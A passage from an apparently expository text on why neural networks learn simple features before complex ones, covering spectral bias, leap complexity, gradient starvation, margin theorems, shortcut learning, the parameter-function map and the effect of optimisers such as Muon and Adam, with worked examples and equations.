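A case with two training examples shows why smooth components have larger eigenvalues. Suppose each example has $K_{ii}=1$ and their overlap is $K_{12}=\rho$. The eigenvalue is $1+\rho$ for errors that are equal on both examples and $1-\rho$ for errors that are opposite. Nearby inputs have similar gradients, so $\rho$ is close to 1. With $\rho=0.9$ the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the network corrects equal errors 19 times as fast as opposite ones. Raising the output at one point also raises it at the neighbouring point, which speeds up learning if both outputs need raising but slows it if one needs lowering. Fitting a slab coordinate requires many such opposite changes over short distances. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*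 (2024) cites several analyses in which the kernels of common architectures strongly favour simple functions.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) tested the order of learning directly in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a deep ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, and measured how much of each frequency the network's output contained during training. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high frequencies had larger amplitudes and so accounted for more of the initial error. Randomly perturbing a trained network's weights also degraded the high frequencies first.

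This result seems to conflict with the digit and pixel example, where the network learned the stronger signal first, but the kernel formula is consistent with both. The initial size of a component, $r_m(0)$, determines how much error training has to remove, and the eigenvalue determines how quickly that error shrinks. Making the pixel brighter changes the inputs and therefore the kernel, whereas making a sine wave taller changes only the target. Rahaman and colleagues also found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more convoluted surface within the input space, so frequency along the data is not a fixed measure of difficulty.

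### Why parity is slow

Parity is an extreme case of a feature with no early gradient. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, the target $y=x_1x_2x_3$ has zero correlation with each input and with each product of two inputs. The gradient for a hidden unit with small random weights therefore contains almost no information about which inputs matter.

Lower-order terms can change this. If $y=x_1+x_1x_2$, the weight on $x_1$ grows immediately. The target still has no correlation with $x_2$ alone, but $E[y\,x_1x_2]=1$, so a unit that already responds to $x_1$ receives a gradient for $x_2$. Emmanuel Abbe and his collaborators say that functions a network can learn this way, one new input at a time, have the staircase property.

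In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) turned the idea into a measure called the leap. For each possible order of a function's terms, they count how many new inputs each term introduces and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest of these values across all orders.

| Function | How the terms introduce inputs | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | One at a time | 1 |
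| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | One, then two together | 2 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | All three together | 3 |

For a function that depends on only a few of its $d$ inputs, they conjecture that the running time of SGD on a fully connected network grows as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 for the first two functions in the table and a million for the third, although all three depend on the same inputs and have the same degree. They prove a version of this for a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, under extra assumptions about how SGD runs. Training again moves from saddle to saddle in this setting.

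The parity of a whole string is the worst case, because no proper subset of the bits carries any information about it. *Unlearnable phases of matter* illustrates this with a one-parameter toy model. The target is the set of all $n$-bit strings with even parity. The model generates such strings but flips each bit with probability $r$, so $r=0$ is correct and $r=\frac12$ gives completely random strings. Near a typical starting point, the gradient for $r$ shrinks in proportion to $(1-2r)^n$, which is about one in a trillion for 40 bits and $r=0.25$.

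In Shah and colleagues' data, learning the simple feature does not help a network learn the complex one. The label depends on the slab coordinate through its square, since $E[y\,x_2^2]=\frac12$, and having learned the linear coordinate does not help a unit learn the slab coordinate, since $E[y\,x_1x_2]=0$. Similarly, a network that has learned to spot ponds gets little or no help in learning to spot bills and feet, unless the two kinds of feature share some parts.

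### Low-order statistics in photographs and text

The slab and the parity both differ between the classes only in higher-order statistics, which can also be measured in natural data. A first-order statistic is an average, such as the average colour of a class of photographs. A second-order statistic describes how two values vary together, a third-order one involves three, and so on. The linear coordinate differs between the classes in its average, the 3-slab coordinate only from the second order upwards, and a parity of $k$ bits only at order $k$. The distributional simplicity bias is the hypothesis that training generally proceeds from low orders to high ones, including on ordinary images and text.

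In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) tested whether networks learn simple statistics of their data first. They trained networks on artificial versions of a photograph dataset that kept only the average of each class, or the average and the covariance, then tested the networks on real photographs. Early in training, these networks did about as well as networks trained on the real images, so the extra information in the real images had made little difference by then. The networks trained on averages alone fell behind first, followed by those trained on averages and covariances.

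*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* tested networks trained on real data with artificial images that matched only the low-order statistics of each class. The networks became good at classifying these images early in training and later lost the ability. In another experiment, the researchers edited images of one class to match the low-order statistics of a different class, and networks early in training assigned the edited images to that other class. This is stronger evidence than a match between two accuracy curves because the researchers changed the statistics and observed the effect on the output. Language models showed a similar progression, with the frequencies of single tokens and short token sequences as the counterparts of low-order image statistics.

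*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) built copies of a text dataset that preserve interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. The transformers' error on low-order interactions levelled off while their error on higher-order ones was still falling.

These studies support the claim that networks learn simple features before complex ones, using data that was not designed to produce that order. They fit the earlier finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that a linear classifier accounts for most of a network's early success. They do not isolate a cause, since small initial weights and a kernel that favours smooth functions could both produce this order. A low-order statistic also isn't necessarily a shortcut. The colour of a robin's breast and the colour of a pond behind a bird are both first-order features, but the robin's colour is part of the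 bird and the pond's is part of the background.

### Later does not mean never

None of these mechanisms by itself explains why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slabs altogether. In the linear network with strengths 3 and 1, the strong mode is 99 per cent complete at time 2.1 and the weak one at 5.75, less than three times as long. In the kernel regime, every component of the error with a positive eigenvalue eventually decays to zero. A function with a large leap is slow to learn, but in theory SGD still learns it. The image and language models also later used higher-order statistics.

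In all of these cases, the simple part leaves some of the target unexplained. Each mode of the linear network has its own residual, $s-a$, which does not shrink when the network learns another mode. But a slab coordinate that predicts the same labels as a linear one has no residual of its own. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* raises the worry that a model may stay at one saddle so long that training converges before it reaches the more complex features. Whether a delay becomes permanent depends on how much error the simple feature leaves behind, and gradient starvation describes this dependence.

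## Why does learning the simple feature hold back the complex one?

When two features predict the same labels, the network learns both from the same residuals. Once the simple feature has made those residuals small, little gradient remains for the complex one. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for a slightly different case, in which features that occur in most examples of a class slow down the learning of features that occur in only a few.

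### A worked example

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a network see two features, $x_1=y$ and $x_2=0.5y$. Both predict every label perfectly with only one cut. The second feature is half as large, so it produces a weaker gradient. We use this weaker gradient to represent complexity, though it understates the disadvantage of a complex feature, because the first gradient for a slab coordinate is far less than half that of a simple feature.

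The network computes $f=a_1x_1+a_2x_2$. As in a two-layer linear network, each weight is the product of two equal factors, $a_i=u_iv_i$, and both weights start at 0.01. The loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which is cross-entropy written for labels of $\pm1$. The size of the residual is then

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}},\qquad yf=a_1+0.5\,a_2 .$$

Let $s_1=1$ and $s_2=0.5$ be the sizes of the two features. The same steps as for the two-layer linear network then give

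$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=2\,a_i\,s_i\,r .$$

Dividing by $a_i$ shows that $\ln a_1$ grows at the rate $2r$ and $\ln a_2$ at the rate $r$. The residual is the same in both, so $\ln a_2$ always grows half as fast, and

$$\frac{a_2}{0.01}=\left(\frac{a_1}{0.01}\right)^{1/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_2=0.1\sqrt{a_1}.$$

When $a_1$ reaches 5, $a_2$ is only about 0.22, so the second feature supplies 0.11 of a logit of 5.11, or about 2 per cent. In a one-layer model that starts at zero, the weights follow $da_i/dt=s_ir$ instead, so $a_2$ is always half of $a_1$ and the second feature supplies 20 per cent. The second layer reduces this share to about 2 per cent because it makes each weight's growth depend on its own size.

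The second feature isn't especially hard to learn. A network trained on it alone reaches a logit of 5 at time 52, compared with time 25 for a network trained on the first feature alone. When a network trains on both, the second feature contributes only 0.12 to the logit at time 52. Shuffling that feature would never change a predicted label, so accuracy alone would suggest that the network ignores it.

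With squared loss, the residual is $1-yf$, so training stops when the output equals the label. The relation $a_2=0.1\sqrt{a_1}$ still holds, which gives final weights of $a_1\approx0.95$ and $a_2\approx0.10$. Without the first feature, $a_2$ would have reached 2. With logistic loss, the residual never reaches zero, so $a_2$ keeps growing slowly, from 0.22 at time 27 to 0.32 at about time 1,450. But $a_1$ doubles to 10 over the same period, and the second feature's share of the logit falls to 1.6 per cent.

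The second feature's share of the logit depends heavily on the starting weights. If both weights start at 1 instead of 0.01, the share is 18 per cent when $a_1$ reaches 5. If both start at 0.0001, it is 0.2 per cent.

### A formal definition of starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect mathematically and proves that it occurs in a simple case. The analysis is in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network's output is a linear function of its weights. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, a penalty on the size of the weights $\theta$.

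Their features are directions in the space of weights, not properties of the input such as colour. To find them, one takes the gradient of the output on each training example, multiplies it by the example's label, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives each feature $j$ a strength $s_j$ and a number $U_{ij}$ for how much it counts in example $i$. The response $z_j$ measures how much the network's outputs use the feature. At the end of training,

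$$z_j^*=\frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_i U_{ij}\,\alpha_i^*,$$

where $\alpha_i^*$ is the size of the residual left on example $i$. The weight penalty keeps these residuals above zero.

The strength of feature 1 doesn't appear in the formula for $z_2^*$, but it can still affect $z_2^*$ through the residuals. Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0 .$$

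In words, strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to the other, even though the other has not changed.

Their main theorem covers two examples and two features, where each example depends mostly on its own feature and slightly on the other's. If feature 1 is stronger, it starves feature 2, meaning that the response to feature 2 falls as feature 1 gets stronger. The proof also assumes that the weight penalty is small compared with the feature strengths, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The researchers also ran a numerical illustration with a larger overlap. When they held $s_2$ at 2 and raised $s_1$ from 2 to 6, the response to feature 1 rose and the response to feature 2 fell.

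The theorem does not cover two fully redundant features. In the worked example, the gradient multiplied by the label is the same for every training example, so the decomposition gives a single feature that combines $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the kernel regime, the proportions of that combination are fixed, so the share of $x_2$ stays at 20 per cent. It drops to 2 per cent only if the weights grow enough to change their own gradients, which the kernel approximation rules out.

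Pezeshki and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary networks outside the kernel regime. In one, each class was a crescent of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a gap of 0.1, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, the Adam optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large logits did.

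This is good evidence for the role of the residual, because the crescents had almost the same shape in both versions and the main change was whether the horizontal coordinate left any errors.

In another experiment, a network had to separate coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7 per cent test accuracy, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. This is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour was also the more predictive feature in training. The best possible classifier for the training data would have followed colour whenever colour and shape disagreed.

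Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful, because neglecting the other features may prevent overfitting if the dominant one still works on new data. To illustrate the harm, they borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so there is no error left for it to learn chess from.

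### What the theorem about slabs proves

The theorem of Shah and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It concerns their stylised data with one linear and one 3-slab coordinate, and a network with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units. Besides the hinge loss and the fixed output weights, it assumes small random input weights, a large input dimension $d$, at least on the order of $d^2$ training examples, large batches and a number of steps that does not grow with $d$. With high probability, the trained network makes almost no errors on new data, and the weights from the two predictive coordinates to each hidden unit $j$ satisfy

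$$|w_{1j}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt k}\left(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\right),\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The linear weights are therefore larger than the slab weights by a factor of at least order $\sqrt d$. This result holds even when the gap between the classes is much smaller on the linear coordinate than on the slab coordinate, and it holds for networks with up to about $d^2/\log d$ hidden units.

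The value $2/\sqrt k$ is the point at which the linear coordinate alone removes the loss. On a positive example, about half the units are active, and together they give the score at which the hinge loss reaches zero:

$$\frac k2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt k}=1 .$$

Starvation was so severe in the worked example because the two layers amplified each other's gradients. Fixing the output weights removes this effect, so the theorem relies instead on the slab's first gradients being small and on training ending before they can grow. The theorem is also asymptotic, and its constant $c$ is unspecified. Even if $c$ were 1, the correction $c/\sqrt{\log d}$ would fall below 10 per cent only when $d$ exceeded about $10^{43}$, so the experiments are better evidence about networks with 50 inputs.

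### Doesn't gradient descent maximise the margin?

These results seem to contradict a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues. When a linear model can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns its weights towards the maximum-margin classifier. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Using several features can increase it, so one might expect training to favour using them all. Shah and colleagues note that, on their stylised data, a large-margin network should give the linear and slab coordinates equal weight.

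The apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "margin". In a linear model, the nearest example's distance to the boundary equals its score divided by the length of the weight vector. For networks with more layers, the corresponding theorems use the ratio of the lowest score of the correct class to the size of the weights in all layers, which is not a distance in input space.

The worked example shows the difference. To maximise the margin, one looks for the smallest weights that give a score of 1. In the one-layer model, the squared size is $a_1^2+a_2^2$, and the constraint is $a_1+0.5a_2=1$. The best solution is $a_1=0.8$ and $a_2=0.4$, with a squared size of 0.8, whereas using the first feature alone costs 1. With product weights, the squared size is

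$$u_1^2+v_1^2+u_2^2+v_2^2=2(a_1+a_2).$$

Measured by the size of the weights, a score of 1 now requires 2 through the first feature and 4 through the second, so the solution with the smallest weights uses only the first. Its boundary lies at a distance of 1 from the examples, compared with 1.12 for the solution that uses both. Training can therefore maximise the margin relative to the weights while producing a smaller margin in input space. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly point out that a large margin in a hidden layer can coexist with a small margin in the input.

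The limit can also be irrelevant to any real training run. If both product weights start at 1, the second feature's share does not fall from 18 per cent to 5 per cent until $a_1$ is about 90. By then the residual is smaller than $10^{-38}$, and gradient flow would take far too long to reach this point in practice. In such cases the size of the starting weights matters more than the maximum-margin solution.

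### A wide network that uses only one coordinate

Morwani and colleagues prove that for a large class of datasets, the maximum-margin solution of a ReLU network ignores every complex feature. In these datasets, the coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate is the simple feature, with positive examples at $\gamma$ or above and negative examples at $-\gamma$ or below, where $\gamma\ge1$. The other coordinates are the complex features. No single threshold separates the classes on any of them, because positive examples occur at both $-1$ and $1$ and negative examples at 0. There can be any number of complex features, but at least one must determine the label.

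The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer, and training uses cross-entropy. It starts in the rich regime, in which the hidden weights change substantially and adapt to the data. If gradient flow converges and some technical conditions hold, the network ends up with only two kinds of hidden unit, and both read only the first coordinate. Its output is

$$f(x)=\frac{\text{ReLU}(1+\gamma x_1)-\text{ReLU}(1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}} .$$

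No other coordinate appears in this formula, so changing the others leaves the logit exactly the same. This is extreme simplicity bias in the strictest sense. Unlike the theorem of Shah and colleagues, this result describes the end of training.

The reason is again that the complex feature needs larger weights to raise the scores by the same amount. The proof compares hidden units of equal size by how much they add to the scores of the correct classes, with positive examples counting for half of the total and a negative example for the other half. For $\gamma=1$, a unit that reads the linear coordinate can add as much as 0.35. A unit that reads one slab coordinate can add at most 0.125, because it can respond to positive examples at $+1$ or at $-1$, but not equally well to both. Using many slab coordinates would move the boundary farther from the examples, but each coordinate would need its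 own hidden units, so the total size of the weights would grow along with the score.

Morwani and colleagues also prove a result for the lazy regime, another name for the kernel regime. It assumes more specific data, in which the first coordinate equals $\gamma y$ and each of the others is $\pm1$ for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Suppose the input has enough dimensions, and $\gamma$ is at least 7 but small compared with $\sqrt d$. If we then combine the first coordinate of one example with the remaining coordinates of another, the predicted label depends only on the first coordinate. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the logit. The result is also less clearly about complexity, because the linear feature has at least seven times the amplitude of each slab.

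To look for the same pattern in photographs, the researchers needed a test that doesn't require naming the features beforehand. They define a network as having low-dimensional dependence if its output depends almost entirely on a few directions in its input and another network could classify well without those directions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy in the rich regime.

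| Dataset | Directions kept, out of 2,048 | Ordinary accuracy | All other directions taken from another image | Only these directions taken from another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet photographs | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 |

The networks relied heavily on a few directions, but replacing all the others still changed the logits by 25 to 39 per cent of their size. In the lazy regime, Waterbirds gave similar results with six directions. Relying on a few directions does not necessarily mean relying on a few features. A pretrained network can already largely recognise objects, and one direction in its output could combine the bird with the background.

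Lyu and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2021. As Morwani and colleagues summarise it, a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms converges to a linear classifier on antisymmetric data, where reversing the sign of every input also reverses the label. This supports a preference for linear rules, but the result doesn't cover Shah and colleagues' slab datasets, because their slabs are symmetrical about zero. A coordinate with four alternating intervals would be antisymmetric.

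### When a larger margin favours the shortcut

In the results so far, the simple feature always predicted the label correctly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that maximising the margin can favour a shortcut even when the shortcut is sometimes wrong and another feature is always right. The model is linear, so its margin is the ordinary distance to the decision boundary.

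Each input has the form $x=[Bz,\,y,\,\delta]$. The first coordinate is a shortcut $z$, which matches the label with probability $\rho$, multiplied by a factor $B>1$ to make it larger. The second is the core feature, which is the label $y$ itself, and the remaining coordinates $\delta$ are Gaussian noise. With $B=10$, $\rho=0.9$, 300 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, the model reached 100 per cent training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40 per cent.

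The model fitted the training examples, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but it did so by using the noise coordinates as a shortcut. This shortcut gave about 30 per cent accuracy on new examples of this kind.

A rough calculation with $B=10$ shows why the noise matters. Let $c$ be the shortcut's contribution to the score and $a$ the core feature's. When the shortcut matches the label, the score for the correct class is $a+c$, and otherwise it is $a-c$. The squared size of the weights is $a^2+c^2/100$, so for the same contribution to the score, the shortcut adds a hundredth as much to the squared size as the core feature does.

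- If the shortcut always matches, the cheapest way to reach a score of 1 is $c=0.99$ and $a=0.01$.
- If it sometimes fails and there are no noise coordinates, both $a+c$ and $a-c$ must be at least 1. The cheapest solution is then $a=1$ and $c=0$, which ignores the shortcut.
- Suppose it fails on 10 examples and there are 1,000 noise coordinates. The model can memorise these examples, because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Raising their scores by $M$ costs about $M^2\cdot10/1{,}000$. With $c=1$, $a=0$ and $M=2$, the total is about 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

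The noise weights also disturb the scores of the other examples, so the third solution needs extra margin. With that margin, its cost is under 0.2, still far below 1.

Puli and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $k$ the number on which the shortcut fails. If $n$ is large enough, $k<n/10$, $d\ge C_1k\log(3n)$ and $B>C_2\sqrt{d/k}$, then with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$ the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does. The result can hold even with fewer weights than training examples, so it doesn't require a large model.

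This failure resembles Shah and colleagues' experiment with the noisy linear coordinate, where networks memorised the ambiguous examples and did not use the slabs to predict new ones. But both of Puli and colleagues' features are linear, and networks prefer the shortcut because its amplitude is larger. They argue that what networks learn early can't explain why they don't learn a better feature later. They also show that their data violate an assumption in Pezeshki and colleagues' analysis, so gradient starvation in that formal sense doesn't explain the result either.

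Puli and colleagues propose equal margins as an alternative to large ones. They prove that when there are fewer dimensions than training examples, a linear model that gives every training example the same positive score for its correct class must use only the core feature. The proof requires at least one example on which the shortcut fails, because otherwise a model could give every example the same score using either feature.

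A different theory predicts less memorisation. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, study which solutions SGD can stay near when its steps are large. They find that, for a given overall sharpness of the loss, solutions that share features across many examples are more stable than those that memorise each example with its own hidden unit. This seems to favour a slab rule over memorising the ambiguous points, but stability only helps if training reaches the slab rule, and a slab coordinate provides very little gradient to lead the network there.

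### Which assumptions change the result

The theorems do not contradict each other, because they concern different data, different networks and different stages of training.

| Result | Data | Network and training | Outcome | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | A linear and a slab feature, both always right | One hidden layer, hinge loss, a constant number of steps | Slab weights stay near zero | The slab's tiny first gradients and the early end of training |
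| Pezeshki and colleagues | Two slightly overlapping directions of unequal strength | Kernel regime, cross-entropy with a weight penalty | The stronger direction reduces the response to the weaker | The overlap between the directions |
| Lyu and colleagues | Antisymmetric | One hidden layer without biases | A linear classifier | The symmetry and the lack of biases |
| Morwani and colleagues, rich regime | One linear feature and any number of complex ones | Infinitely wide hidden layer, cross-entropy, convergence | The logit ignores every complex feature | The cost of hidden units, and $\gamma\ge1$ |
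| Morwani and colleagues, lazy regime | One linear feature and many slabs | Kernel regime, maximum margin | The predicted label ignores the slabs | A linear feature at least seven times as large |
| Puli and colleagues | A large shortcut that sometimes fails and a small perfect feature | Linear model, cross-entropy, convergence | The shortcut outweighs the perfect feature | The shortcut's size and enough noise to memorise its failures |

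How learning the simple feature holds back the complex one depends mainly on whether the simple feature predicts every training label correctly. If it does, learning it can by itself remove almost all of the gradient, and the loss function and starting weights determine how much the complex feature still grows. If it gets some examples wrong, those exceptions still supply gradient, so gradient starvation can't be the whole explanation. The outcome then depends on whether the network can fit the exceptions more easily by learning the complex feature than by memorising them.

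None of these theorems covers a deep network of ordinary width trained to convergence on a linear and a slab feature. The evidence that the complex feature stays unused in that case comes from experiments.

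## Does the preference come from gradient descent or from the network itself?

The theorems on starvation and margins describe which solutions gradient descent reaches. They don't rule out the possibility that most weight settings that fit the training data rely on the simple feature, in which case almost any search method would find one of them. Researchers have tested this by searching for weights without gradient descent, and by training the same network with different optimisers.

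The network itself seems to affect accuracy on ordinary test data more than the optimiser does. But networks that are equally accurate on that data can rely on different features, and the optimiser can strongly affect which ones they use.

### Counting functions instead of weights

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, and drawing weights at random produces each function $f$ with some probability $P(f)$.

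There are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions of the seven-bit inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues used. If random weights made all of them equally likely, a sample of any feasible size would almost certainly contain no repeats, but some simple functions appeared many times in their sample.

They explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

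Here $K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a=1$, ten extra bits of complexity reduce the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of 1,024.

The bound comes from describing $f$ in two steps, first stating the network's architecture and then picking out $f$ with a code that gives frequent functions short names. In the best such code, the name of $f$ takes about $-\log_2P(f)$ bits. The shortest description of $f$ can't be longer than this one, so $K(f)\le-\log_2P(f)+\text{constant}$, which rearranges to the bound with $a=1$. The argument works only if the map has a short description, and Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it does.

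The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare. The evidence for the bias comes from the sampling rather than the bound, because a map that made all $2^{128}$ functions equally likely would also satisfy the bound.

### Fitting the data without gradients

Suppose one draws random weights repeatedly and keeps only the settings that fit a training set $S$. Each function that fits then appears with probability

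$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}.$$

This is a Bayesian posterior with $P(f)$ as the prior, and it doesn't involve gradients or a path through weight space. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared it with $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, the probability that a network trained with SGD or a variant ends up computing $f$.

The two probabilities were strongly correlated across a range of architectures and datasets, and the posterior strongly favoured functions with low error and low complexity. Mingard concludes that the parameter-function map is the main reason why networks with more weights than training examples predict well. The optimiser, batch size and learning rate cause smaller differences.

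Sampling random networks directly is infeasible for realistic training sets, so the study estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes. Gaussian processes describe random networks exactly only in the limit of infinite width, so the comparison is most convincing for wide networks.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. They also used a search method that never computes a gradient. Both methods produced test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. The training sets had to be tiny because the chance that random weights fit the data falls quickly with each added example.

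Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, so a preference for each simple function over each complex one is not enough to explain these results. Fewer than $2^{21}$ of the $2^{128}$ functions can have a description of 20 bits or less. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* addressed this problem for functions of binary inputs. The study varied the prior by moving the random weights between an ordered and a chaotic regime, combined each prior with the data, and accurately predicted which functions SGD would find. The bias towards simple functions was strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

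### The bias depends on how the network is built

Not every neural network prefers simple functions. *Neural Redshift* examined networks with random weights and traced the preference to particular components, including ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations). Other designs favoured more complex functions, and the study reports that one can build an architecture biased towards any level of complexity.

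Scaling up the weights shows how an activation function can have this effect. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms by 10 scales the final score by a positive factor, so its sign stays the same for every input and the decision boundary doesn't move. In a network with sine units, the same change makes each first-layer unit oscillate ten times as fast, so the network computes a more complicated function.

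The activation function and the scale of the weights also affect gradient descent, so changing either in a trained network can't show whether the preference comes from gradient descent or from the network itself. Networks with random weights avoid this problem because they haven't been trained.

### From whole functions to two features

A bias over whole functions doesn't by itself determine which of two redundant features a network will use. For example, the linear network in the discussion of gradient starvation computes $f=a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ from two features that always agree, $x_1=y$ and $x_2=0.5y$.

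If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution, we can keep every pair that classifies the training data correctly, which requires $a_1+0.5a_2>0$. We can then test the network on a swapped example, where $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.5$. The network follows the first feature if $a_1-0.5a_2>0$. The boundaries of these two conditions meet at an angle of $2\arctan(0.5)\approx53$ degrees, so 127 of the 180 degrees of directions that fit the training data follow the first feature, or about 70 per cent.

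Gradient descent from zero follows the first feature every time because it keeps $a_2$ at exactly half of $a_1$. Random sampling favours the same feature here, but much less strongly.

On ordinary test data, all these networks give the same correct answers. When the full set of inputs is too large to list, researchers have to identify a function by its labels on such data, so a network that follows the first feature and one that follows the second count as the same function. The probabilities under sampling and gradient descent would then agree perfectly, even though the two methods differ in how often they produce networks that follow each feature. A correlation like Mingard's can therefore occur even when the two methods differ greatly in which features their networks rely on.

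The probability that a network uses a feature depends on how many rules use that feature, as well as on how likely each rule is. Suppose one rule using only the digit has probability $2^{-20}$, while $2^{15}$ different rules using the photograph have probability $2^{-30}$ each. Each photograph rule is about a thousand times less likely than the digit rule, but together they have probability $2^{-15}$, which is 32 times that of the digit rule. To predict from the parameter-function map which feature a network will rely on, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the rules that use each feature. Scimeca and colleagues' basins of attraction are the closest attempt at this for competing image cues, and they favour colour, as trained networks do.

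### How Muon changes the update

Muon is an optimiser that has recently become popular because it trains quickly. Dragutinović and colleagues mention the language model DeepSeek-V4 among its uses. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix. At each step it takes the gradient, averaged with earlier gradients, and writes it as

$$G=U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. It then discards the strengths and updates the weights by

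$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top.$$

This is called an orthogonalised update because all its non-zero singular values equal 1. Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation. Spectral gradient descent, the simplified version in the theory, uses the exact decomposition and does not average over time.

Adam also evens out the sizes of updates, but for each weight separately. It divides a weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Without the averaging, Adam moves every weight by the same amount and keeps only the sign of its gradient. A small matrix shows the difference:

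$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{sign}(G)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad UV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient $G$ has strength 4 along $(1,1)$ and 2 along $(1,-1)$. The orthogonalised update moves equally far along both directions. The sign update moves only along $(1,1)$, because neither direction lines up with a single weight. If $G$ were diagonal, the two updates would be identical.

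### The weak mode finishes first

For a two-layer linear network under gradient flow, the time to learn a mode of strength $s$ is proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Orthogonalisation changes the equations for the two layers' weights $u$ and $v$. Their gradients are $v(s-uv)$ and $u(s-uv)$, and the spectral version replaces both with 1 until the mode is learned:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{dv}{dt}=1\quad\text{while }uv<s.$$

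Both weights start near zero and equal $t$ until the mode is fully learned at $t=\sqrt s$, so the learned product is $a(t)=\min(t^2,s)$. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, assuming that the initial weights line up with the modes.

When the two modes have strengths of 3 and 1, the weak mode takes about 2.6 times as long as the strong one to reach the halfway point under gradient flow. Under the spectral version, both modes grow at the same speed, and the weak one finishes first, at time 1 compared with 1.73 for the strong one. The plateaus also disappear, because the step no longer shrinks when the gradient does.

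Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for linear attention. Under gradient flow, the model learns one attention head at a time, but under spectral gradient flow all heads grow together at the same rate.

### Evidence that Adam and Muon rely less on the shortcut

Learning all modes at the same speed should help if the core feature is the weak mode. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues show this for a linear model and classes of unequal size, where the rarest class corresponds to the weakest mode. They prove that, under certain conditions, spectral gradient flow has a lower loss on that class than ordinary gradient flow, and that the gap grows at least linearly with time until spectral gradient flow has fitted the class. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so in this model the advantage exists only if training stops early.

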